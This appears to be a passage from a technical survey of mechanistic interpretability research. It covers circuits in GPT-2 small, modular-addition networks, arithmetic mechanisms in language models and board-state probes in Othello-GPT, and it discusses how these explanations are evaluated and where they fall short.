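where v_j is the value at position j and G_ij is either 0 or 1. The better the query and key match, the more likely the gate is to open. Training minimises the number of open gates while holding the model's loss close to its original level. The weights that get through no longer have to add up to one, so an idle head can add nothing at all and has no need of a sink.

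The sparse version of GPT-2 used 0.22 per cent of its possible connections, and the sparse version of OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, used 0.44 per cent. Loss rose slightly in both, from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo. On a task of copying a letter sequence, Draye and colleagues needed 9 heads to account for 90 per cent of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. They also examined ten attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another on a single prompt. To account for 90 per cent of that influence, they needed 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs (pairs of positions linked by a head) and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse GPT-2 than in the original.

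The model completes one of their prompts, "The opposite of 'large' is", with "small". In the sparse model, five heads carried 80 per cent of the influence from features for "large" to the answer, compared with more than forty heads in the original. The five attention patterns show that information could have come from the position of "large", but not what the heads moved from there, why they attended to that position or what later layers did with the result.

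Draye and colleagues had to trace the features behind the queries and keys to find out why the heads attended to the position of "large". Features for both "opposite" and "large" had shaped the keys, so "opposite" helped direct the attention there. The attention pattern alone would not have shown this. The simpler circuit also comes from a retrained model, so it may not describe the original GPT-2. The two models make similar predictions, but the disputes of 2019 showed that models can agree on their predictions while attending to different things.

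## The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) combined attention patterns with interventions to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model has 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads, and it almost always gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". The researchers called the task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object.

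A model can find the right answer by listing the names so far, discarding any name that appears twice and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argued that 26 of the heads together carry out this procedure.

### Working back from the answer

The main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name ("Mary") minus that of the wrong one ("John"). Over 100,000 prompts built from 15 sentence templates, it averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The measure ignores every other word, which is useful because the right name's probability averaged only 49 per cent.

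To find the heads behind this preference, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching. It confines a change to the direct route from one head to one receiver, such as the logits or another head's query, whereas ordinary activation patching lets every later component respond to the change. The method uses a second prompt in which no name repeats, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". The researchers run both prompts and save the activations. They then rerun the first prompt with the chosen head's output taken from the second and all other heads held at their original values, and record what arrives at the receiver. Finally, they run the first prompt again with the recorded value inserted at the receiver, let everything after it respond, and measure the logit difference.

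Only a few heads had a large direct effect on the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero) sharply lowered the logit difference. Wang and colleagues called these heads name movers. At the final word, "to", they give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. Their OV circuits copy whatever name the heads attend to. That name was among the five highest logits more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

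Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 had the opposite effect. These negative name movers also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that they make the model's predictions less confident, which reduces the loss when a prediction is wrong. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) calls 10.7 a copy-suppression head, a role McDougall and colleagues had identified.

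### How the name movers avoid John

The name movers would copy "John" just as well, so something must direct their attention to "Mary". Wang and colleagues used path patching to the name movers' queries and found four heads in layers 7 and 8. When they patched these heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They called these four heads "S-inhibition heads", where S stands for subject.

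The S-inhibition heads read mainly from the second "John" and send two signals. One carries the name to avoid, and the other carries the position to avoid, where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the signals by patching in S-inhibition outputs from altered prompts. Swapping the first two names, so that the position signal pointed to the wrong place, changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, and the model now preferred "John". Reversing only the name signal lowered it to 1.77. A simple formula fits the results with an average error of 7 per cent of the original difference:

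logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 when the position signal is correct and −1 when it is reversed. T is 1 for the correct name, −1 for the reversed name and 0 for an unrelated one.

The S-inhibition heads barely need to attend to the first "John", because earlier heads have already recorded its position at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads, with the help of previous-token heads, attend from the second "John" to "and", the word after the first "John". An induction head normally promotes the word it attends to, here "and", but in this circuit later heads use its output as a pointer to the first "John". The standard test for induction heads, which uses repeated random tokens, would identify these heads but not reveal this second use.

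| Class | Heads | Position | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "and" | record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | find the first "John" |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | find the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | "to" | copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | lower the score of the copied name |
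| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | mostly take over if the name movers fail |

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. When they knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. Before the knockout, only four of the eight backup heads behaved much like name movers, and one of the others mostly copied the subject.

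The circuit consists only of attention heads, but the MLP layers stayed active throughout. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little damage, but removing all of them together changed the logit difference to −1.1. The explanation therefore relies on computation in the MLP layers that it does not describe.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues turned three informal requirements for a circuit into measurements. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference. To calculate F(C), they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over prompts that use three different names. This preserves the information that a name should come next but removes information about which name repeats.

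Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, also scored well on this test, so the absence of half the heads could not be detected by faithfulness alone.

Completeness is more demanding. If a model has two copies of a mechanism, either copy is faithful on its own, but an explanation should include both. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same set of heads, K, from the circuit and from the full model, and required

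|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

to be small for every possible K. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, too many to test. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. But when they searched for bad cases by adding one head at a time, they found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. One such set contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Wang and colleagues could not say what these mixed sets revealed about the missing parts.

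Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter, at least after some others are removed. Removing head 8.10 lowered the circuit's logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24 when the other three S-inhibition heads were already gone. The weakest backup heads barely passed. Removing head 9.0, for example, lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop equal to about 1 per cent of the full model's logit difference. Every head made a measurable difference, so the circuit passed this test more convincingly than the completeness test.

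### What the faithfulness score depends on

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that the 87 per cent score depended heavily on how Wang and colleagues removed the rest of the model. They varied whether to replace a head's whole output or only single connections, whether the replacement was an average or a value from one other prompt, and whether to treat token positions separately. Some combinations gave scores below zero and others above 100 per cent. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which replaced connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100 per cent. The isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, so the omitted connections must normally weaken that preference.

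No ablation method is correct for every purpose, because the method partly defines the task. Setting activations to zero also removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to supply that too. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates the proportion of x's in the text so far. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens. Replacing that connection's value with its value from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same, but replacing it with zero breaks the model. Earlier researchers had marked three automated methods as wrong for omitting the connection. When Miller and colleagues matched the reference circuit to the kind of ablation used, all three methods scored perfectly.

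The scores also varied widely between prompts, with outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) argues that these extremes are largely harmless because faithfulness is a ratio. If the model scores "Mary" 0.01 higher than the other name and the circuit scores it 1 higher, faithfulness is 10,000 per cent even though both rank "Mary" first. A huge score therefore need not mean that the circuit has failed catastrophically, but the score alone is a poor guide to whether the circuit and the model agree on a given prompt.

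### Prompts that should defeat the procedure

Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" just before John hands over the drink should make the three-step procedure fail, because both names then appear twice and discarding duplicates leaves no name to choose. Wang and colleagues found that the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 23.4 per cent of such prompts, up from 0.7 per cent without the added sentence. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. The increase in errors supports the view that the model detects duplicates. But the model still gave the right name the higher probability more than three-quarters of the time, which the procedure does not explain.

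In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) examined prompts that repeat the indirect object once or twice more. The published circuit still worked when they ran it on its own. They called the reason S2 hacking, where S2 is the second mention of the subject. The circuit keeps its duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John". At the second "Mary", the test replaces those heads' outputs with averages, which removes the evidence that "Mary" is also a duplicate. The S-inhibition heads then suppress only "John", so the circuit gives the right answer.

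The full model does not benefit from this erasure, so an isolated circuit can succeed for a reason that doesn't apply to the model. For the new prompts, Nainani and colleagues found circuits that reused all 26 heads and added only 10 or 20 connections between them. They took this as evidence that circuits are more flexible than researchers had assumed. The list of heads generalized to these prompts better than the account of what the heads compute.

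On most of the standard prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong, the published circuit gives the right answer. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) generated 100,000 such prompts, and the model chose the wrong name on 884 of them. The circuit agreed with 99.5 per cent of the model's correct choices but only 15.2 per cent of its errors. This would be a serious weakness in an audit, because auditors usually need to explain a model's failures.

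Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing parts. Restoring 63 head outputs at particular positions raised agreement on a fresh set of errors from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. Part of the missing computation involved the object being given. In one test, they left the prompt unchanged but made the restored heads read "snack" in place of the original object, such as "bone". This corrected 107 of the 137 errors that the larger circuit had newly reproduced. The object has no role in the three-step procedure, but it affected how the S-inhibition heads influenced the name movers.

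*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) found an even larger effect of the object. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of 45 prompts about giving someone "the keys", compared with 19 of 255 prompts about other objects. The paper counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, so these rates are not comparable with Wang and colleagues'. A sparse-autoencoder feature labelled as cryptographic keys was active on the failed prompts, which suggested that the model had confused two meanings of the word. The feature predicted the failures, but removing it was not enough to fix them. Accuracy on the 45 "keys" prompts went from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent.

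### Searching for circuits automatically

Tracing the circuit by hand took a lot of work, and researchers have since automated much of the search. GPT-2 small has roughly 32,000 connections at the level of heads and MLP layers, according to *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026). Automatic circuit discovery (ACDC; Conmy et al., 2023) starts at the output and works backwards, patching one connection at a time. It permanently deletes a connection if patching it changes the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold.

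Testing connections individually is slow, so edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all of their effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate for connection e is

effect of e ≈ (a_e(x′) − a_e(x)) · ∂L/∂a_e

Here a_e is the value the connection carries, x and x′ are the original and altered prompts, and L measures performance. The gradient ∂L/∂a_e only describes small changes, so the estimate can be poor when the change is large. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. Both methods average each connection's score over a dataset and keep the connections with the largest scores.

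Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to compare such methods. It scores circuits at a range of sizes and, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, distinguishes components that improve performance from those that have any effect, including a harmful one. Zhang and colleagues used several of its tasks to test whether circuits in larger models reproduce the models' errors. On difficult science questions, a circuit with 1 per cent of the connections in Gemma-2 2B preserved 80.3 per cent of the model's correct choices and 54.4 per cent of its wrong ones. Such gaps arise partly because wrong answers tend to win by small margins, so a small disturbance can flip them. When Zhang and colleagues compared only answers with equal margins, several of the gaps on the science questions shrank, and one disappeared. The gap remained for every circuit they tested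 on the indirect-object task.

The circuits that these methods find are also unstable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) reran EAP and its variants on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, and also paraphrased prompts and changed the settings. Small changes produced very different circuits. Approximation error was only part of the cause, because on the indirect-object task a connection's effect varied greatly between prompts even when they calculated it exactly. Averaging over a limited sample is therefore an unreliable way to decide which connections belong in the circuit.

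Wu and colleagues reduced one source of this instability with CEAP, a method that weights the gradient at each step by how far the connection's value moves in that step. The circuits it found from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more. But the circuits still depended on how the prompts were worded. When GPT-2 small had to match a verb to its subject, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. Wu and colleagues concluded that it may not be possible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task, because people can phrase the task in countless ways.

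Averaging over a varied dataset can hide such differences. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed two tasks that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handles differently, adding numbers and remembering which object is in which box. The circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on its own task and −0.17 on the box task. The circuit for boxes scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found from an equal mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Twenty-eight per cent of its connections appeared in both of the separate circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit and 55 per cent only in the box circuit. The search had combined two mechanisms, but the faithfulness scores did not show this.

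Even within a single task, a circuit found for one variant of the prompts may not work on another. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, made for example by adding a third person to the indirect-object prompts or changing active sentences to passive ones. The circuit for each variant worked on the other in only 43 pairs. For the indirect-object task, this was true of 3 pairs out of 21, and in 4 pairs neither circuit worked on the other variant. They recommend grouping prompts by which connections seem important, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, since similar importance scores do not prove that the model processes two prompts in the same way.

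### AI agents that remember the circuit

Automated search produces a list of connections, but someone still has to work out what the components do. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave this job to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent could inspect attention patterns, apply the logit lens and design its own patching experiments. On six published circuits, its explanations were often close to the human researchers' explanations but seldom matched them perfectly.

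For the indirect-object circuit, however, the agent might already have memorised the answer. When asked about the circuit without running any experiments, Claude listed the heads by number and described their roles. It named the three name movers and four S-inhibition heads correctly, but its list of duplicate-token heads included two that Wang and colleagues had not classed that way. Claude had not mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, so Haklay and colleagues found the problem only because they tested for it. GPT-5, which graded the explanations, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit.

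Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled results into the agent's experimental results to test how much it relied on memory. Accuracy fell substantially once the scrambled share passed 70 per cent, so memory cannot account for all of the agent's success. Accuracy barely changed with less noise, either because the agent could still detect the real pattern or because it was partly relying on memory. Success on a well-known circuit is therefore weak evidence that an agent could explain an unfamiliar one.

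Haklay and colleagues also devised a test that does not rely on a published explanation of the heads. They swapped the weights of two heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed, on the assumption that heads with the same function should be interchangeable. They then scored different groupings from −1 to 1 on how well they kept interchangeable heads together. Wang and colleagues' classes scored 0.21, while random groupings averaged −0.28, which is modest support for the classes.

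## Modular addition: a network explained almost completely

Addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible questions, so an explanation of how a network does it can be checked on every one, which is impossible for the indirect-object task. The sum wraps around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12, so 50 + 70 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of these questions and worked out how it answers the rest. The network has four attention heads and 512 neurons, few enough to examine individually.

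### Addition as rotation

This network represents each number as five angles, one for each of the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency k, the number a has the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113, and the token vector for a contains cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a). At frequency 14, adding 1 to a number moves it 14/113 of the way around a circle.

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, x = w_k a and y = w_k b, which the attention and MLP layers do with two standard identities:

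cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Both identities multiply a value that depends on a by a value that depends on b. Attention can produce such products, because a head multiplies what it reads by an attention weight. In this network the weight on a is itself a wave, close to

0.5 + α(cos(w_k a) − cos(w_k b)) + β(sin(w_k a) − sin(w_k b))

with constants α and β for each head. Two heads use these weights to form products, and the other two mainly amplify the sines and cosines.

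The final matrices compare the combined angle with the angle of every candidate answer c. The logit for c is roughly a weighted sum over the five frequencies:

logit(c) ≈ Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c))

A cosine peaks at 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, so the correct answer gets the maximum score at every frequency.

Take 50 + 70. At frequency 14, the number 50 lies 22/113 of a turn around the circle, because 50 × 14 = 700, which leaves a remainder of 22 when divided by 113. The number 70 lies at 76/113. The angles add up to 98/113, which is also the position of the right answer, 7. But 112 lies at 99/113, so this frequency barely separates 112 from 7. At frequency 35, the two are almost on opposite sides of the circle. With equal weights on the five frequencies, the scores are:

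| Frequency | c = 7 (correct) | c = 112 | c = 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

### Removing frequencies and watching them form

The logit formula explains 95 per cent of the variation in the network's logits over all possible questions. Nanda and colleagues also tested it by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the other frequencies were evidently noise. When they replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using a single frequency, the loss rose by only 3 per cent and accuracy did not change. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, used the same algorithm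 with different sets of frequencies.

The explanation also helped researchers understand grokking, a delayed jump in accuracy during training. The network soon answered its training questions perfectly, but it failed on new ones until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent. Nanda and colleagues tracked it with two measures. Restricted loss measures the error when only the key frequencies are kept in the logits, so it falls as the general algorithm develops. Excluded loss measures the error on the training questions when those frequencies are removed, so it stays low as long as the network relies on memorised answers.

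The network spent the first 1,400 passes memorising answers. From then until about pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, which indicated that the general algorithm was forming even though the loss on new questions stayed flat. The jump came afterwards, as weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) removed the memorised answers. An auditor could not have used these measures to predict the jump, because they depend on frequencies identified in the finished network. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) has since attributed the emergence of such frequencies in two-layer networks to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which random starting values give some frequencies an advantage.

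### The Clock and the Pizza

A small change to the architecture can produce a different algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. With ordinary attention, a typical network used the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. When they fixed the attention to always give both numbers equal weight, it could no longer multiply the inputs, and the network learned an algorithm they call the Pizza.

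The Pizza algorithm starts with the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle:

midpoint = cos(w_k(a − b)/2) × (cos(w_k(a + b)/2), sin(w_k(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies along a line whose angle is half that of a + b. The MLP layer doubles the angle, which gives the logit

|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The first factor makes the answer less certain when a and b are far apart on the circle. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both midpoints fall at the centre, so the method can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. A network can compensate by using several circles that place different pairs of numbers opposite each other. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8 per cent accuracy and three gave 91.4 per cent.

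Zhong and colleagues isolated each of the three main circles in this network and compared the resulting logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. When they gradually increased the strength of attention, networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and some may have combined the two. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks had clearly circular representations, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did.

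*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. Whether two networks use "the same algorithm" depends partly on how detailed the description is. An auditor who wants to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong needs the more detailed description, because only the Pizza has trouble with opposite numbers.

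The early accounts also left a gap in the middle. Nanda and colleagues described what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out, but not how its neurons turn one into the other. Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the layer doubles the angle by trying every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained the doubling in Pizza networks. The neurons for each frequency respond to different angles φ, spread around the circle, and their sum approximates an integral over the whole circle:

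∫ ReLU(cos(w_k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(w_k c + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w_k(a + b − c))

Each neuron contributes something like one thin rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. In the network studied most closely, the estimate was off by only 3 to 5 per cent.

The Clock formula matched this Pizza network's complete logits better than the Pizza formula did, explaining 98 per cent of the variation compared with 86, so anyone who identified the algorithm from the logits alone would have picked the wrong one. Yip and colleagues traced the better match to a second, weaker response in each neuron at twice its main frequency, which helps most when the two numbers are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues had noticed similar helper circles but judged that they had little effect on the final predictions.

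### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

An explanation that fits well on average can still fail on some inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test, using the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy. The proof combines a program that calculates a lower bound on accuracy from the network's weights with a mathematical argument that the bound is always valid. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy, but this is impossible for a language model. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof.

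The example network picks the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. It has one attention head and no MLP layer. The head attends more to larger numbers, with the weight multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the number it attends to. Checking all 16.8 million inputs takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations and gives an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent across 151 trained networks.

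The first shortcut works because a head takes a weighted average. If the network is right on simpler inputs, with at most three distinct numbers each, it must also be right on the more varied inputs built from the same numbers. This cuts the work by a factor of roughly four million, to about 2^25 operations, and still guarantees 95.31 per cent accuracy. To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues stopped checking some combinations and assumed the worst about them. One such proof takes about 2^21 operations but guarantees only 70.2 per cent, and a version with a simpler account of attention guarantees 31.6 per cent.

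Even the 95.31 per cent guarantee leaves nearly 800,000 inputs uncovered. The network gets almost all of them right, but the proof does not show this, so it would be of limited use to an auditor worried about one rare failure.

Unexplained noise is the main reason the bounds loosen. Ten errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 3, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs must allow for 10. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the matrix that determines attention. One simple pattern, a preference for larger numbers, accounts for nearly all of the matrix and is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern, so simplifying the finished matrix causes little error. But when they simplified each of the matrices that are multiplied to produce it, and assumed the small errors combined in the worst way, the bound became useless. They suspect there is often no short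 explanation of why such errors cancel, which would be a serious obstacle in a model with dozens of layers.

The same problem affected the proof for the Pizza network's MLP layer. Yip and colleagues could guarantee only that the error was below 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency, although the actual error was 3 to 5 per cent. They could not efficiently account for how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel.

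Compact proofs have been more successful at exposing incomplete explanations. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the account of modular addition to networks that perform other operations, such as combining two rearrangements of five objects, with matrices taking the place of angles. Stander and colleagues later proposed a different algorithm for the same task, based on subgroups of the rearrangements. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both papers described real properties of individual neurons but not how the neurons work together.

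Wu and colleagues could not derive a useful guarantee of accuracy from either earlier explanation. With their own explanation, they could guarantee at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. For roughly half of the networks they could guarantee nothing, and many of these networks did not fit the explanation. A proof can also fail when the explanation is right, because the method of proof may underestimate the network's accuracy. But the causal experiments that Stander and colleagues had used were weak evidence too. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that could not be using the subgroup algorithm, the results still supported that algorithm.

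### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from general text, and it is less clear that they use a simple algorithm. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J, and concluded that these models rely on a "bag of heuristics". For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each adds a little to the logit of 158, and together they make it the highest.

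Nikankin and colleagues found a circuit of MLP layers and a few attention heads in Llama 3 8B, with a faithfulness of 0.96. About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each middle and late layer were enough for high faithfulness. They matched 91 per cent of these neurons to at least one heuristic. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, on the prompts it applied to, and by less on other prompts.

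The heuristics explain less about why the model makes mistakes. Prompts that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons, on average, than prompts it got right. The neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was only slightly weaker on the prompts it got wrong.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something much closer to the Clock in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled each number from 0 to 99 as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers:

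vector for a ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100]

C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. In GPT-J, patching the fitted helix vector for the first number into a prompt that contained a different one raised the logit of the correct sum by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's actual activations and 3.09 for a polynomial fit with the same number of terms. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLP layers turn it into logits.

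Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers use trigonometric identities to combine the two helices, but they could not isolate this crucial step either. The helix also fitted other tasks less well. For division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, a general-purpose compression of the activations to the same size worked better, so the models may also represent numbers in other ways.

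These two accounts of language models are partly compatible. A neuron that responds to even numbers is a heuristic, but it could also be responding to the circle that repeats every 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark say the Clock may be one of several methods working together, and Claude 3.5 Haiku also appears to add along parallel paths. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits, as evidence that models do more than apply heuristics. But *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) finds that neurons in three small Llama 3 models mostly kept the same heuristics whether a problem was written in symbols, words or code, although agreement was lower for division.

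The answer may also differ between models. GPT-J and Llama 3 represent a number such as 226 as a single token, while Gemma 2 9B uses a separate token for each digit and needs another mechanism to combine them.

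## Othello-GPT: probes that found a board inside a model

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can flip many times in a game, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds a square. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves and tested whether its activations encoded the state of the board.

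Othello-GPT has 8 layers and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary is 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move (four discs are already in the centre at the start). Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves and gave it no information about the rules or the shape of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a model trained on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of just 0.02 per cent.

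### Decoding the board

Li and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream after each layer, with labels from an ordinary program that works out the true board. For one square, a linear probe calculates

p = softmax(Wx)

where x is the activation vector, with 512 entries, and W has three rows, one each for black, white and empty. Training adjusts only W, and the probe's score is its error rate on fresh activations.

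One baseline for the probes' error rates is to always guess "empty", which is wrong about 47 per cent of the time. A network with random weights is a stricter baseline, because its activations still carry some information about the moves. Li and colleagues tested both linear and nonlinear probes. The nonlinear probes were small networks with a hidden layer. The ranges below cover all eight layers.

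| Probe | Error on a random network | Error on Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7–28.9% | 20.4–23.1% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4–26.4% | 1.7–11.3% |

Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but in a nonlinear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a linear probe works if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is. The probe's accuracy reached 99.6 per cent with these labels, compared with 75.0 per cent with labels for black and white.

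A linear probe can't convert "mine" and "yours" labels into black and white. A square is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, and no weighted sum of whose square it is and whose turn it is separates black from white. A nonlinear probe can do the conversion, so the 2022 probes may have been doing part of the computation that seemed to happen in the model. The "mine" and "yours" labels also suit the task better, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players.

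A probe can only test for a concept that someone has thought to label. Labelling each square separately worked for Othello, but *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on Sudoku organises its representation around the puzzle's larger substructures instead of single cells.

### Editing the board

Li and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the board to choose moves. They picked a square, such as one holding a white disc, and adjusted the activations until the probe reported a black disc there:

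x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's output is from the edited board, and α sets the size of each step. The researchers repeated the edit at every later layer because information about the original board would otherwise return.

If the edited board has N legal moves, the model's top N predictions should be exactly those moves. Li and colleagues counted each illegal move among the predictions and each missing legal move as an error. Over 1,000 edits, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the unedited model's predictions. For a second set of 1,000 edits, which produced boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The second result is especially good evidence that the model uses the board, since such positions can't have appeared in its training data.

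Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simpler edit, adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors and erasing one left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 in each case without the edit.

Edits can also show which squares a prediction depends on. In the model trained on random games, Li and colleagues found that these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. In a second model, trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if the model had learned some strategy.

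### Why a good probe score can mislead

Most properties that researchers probe for are harder to edit and check than an Othello board, so they often rely on the probe's accuracy alone. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how a probe can reach high accuracy by learning the task itself. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. They then built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo had no reason to represent these tags, so a probe could only succeed by memorising them. They defined

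selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

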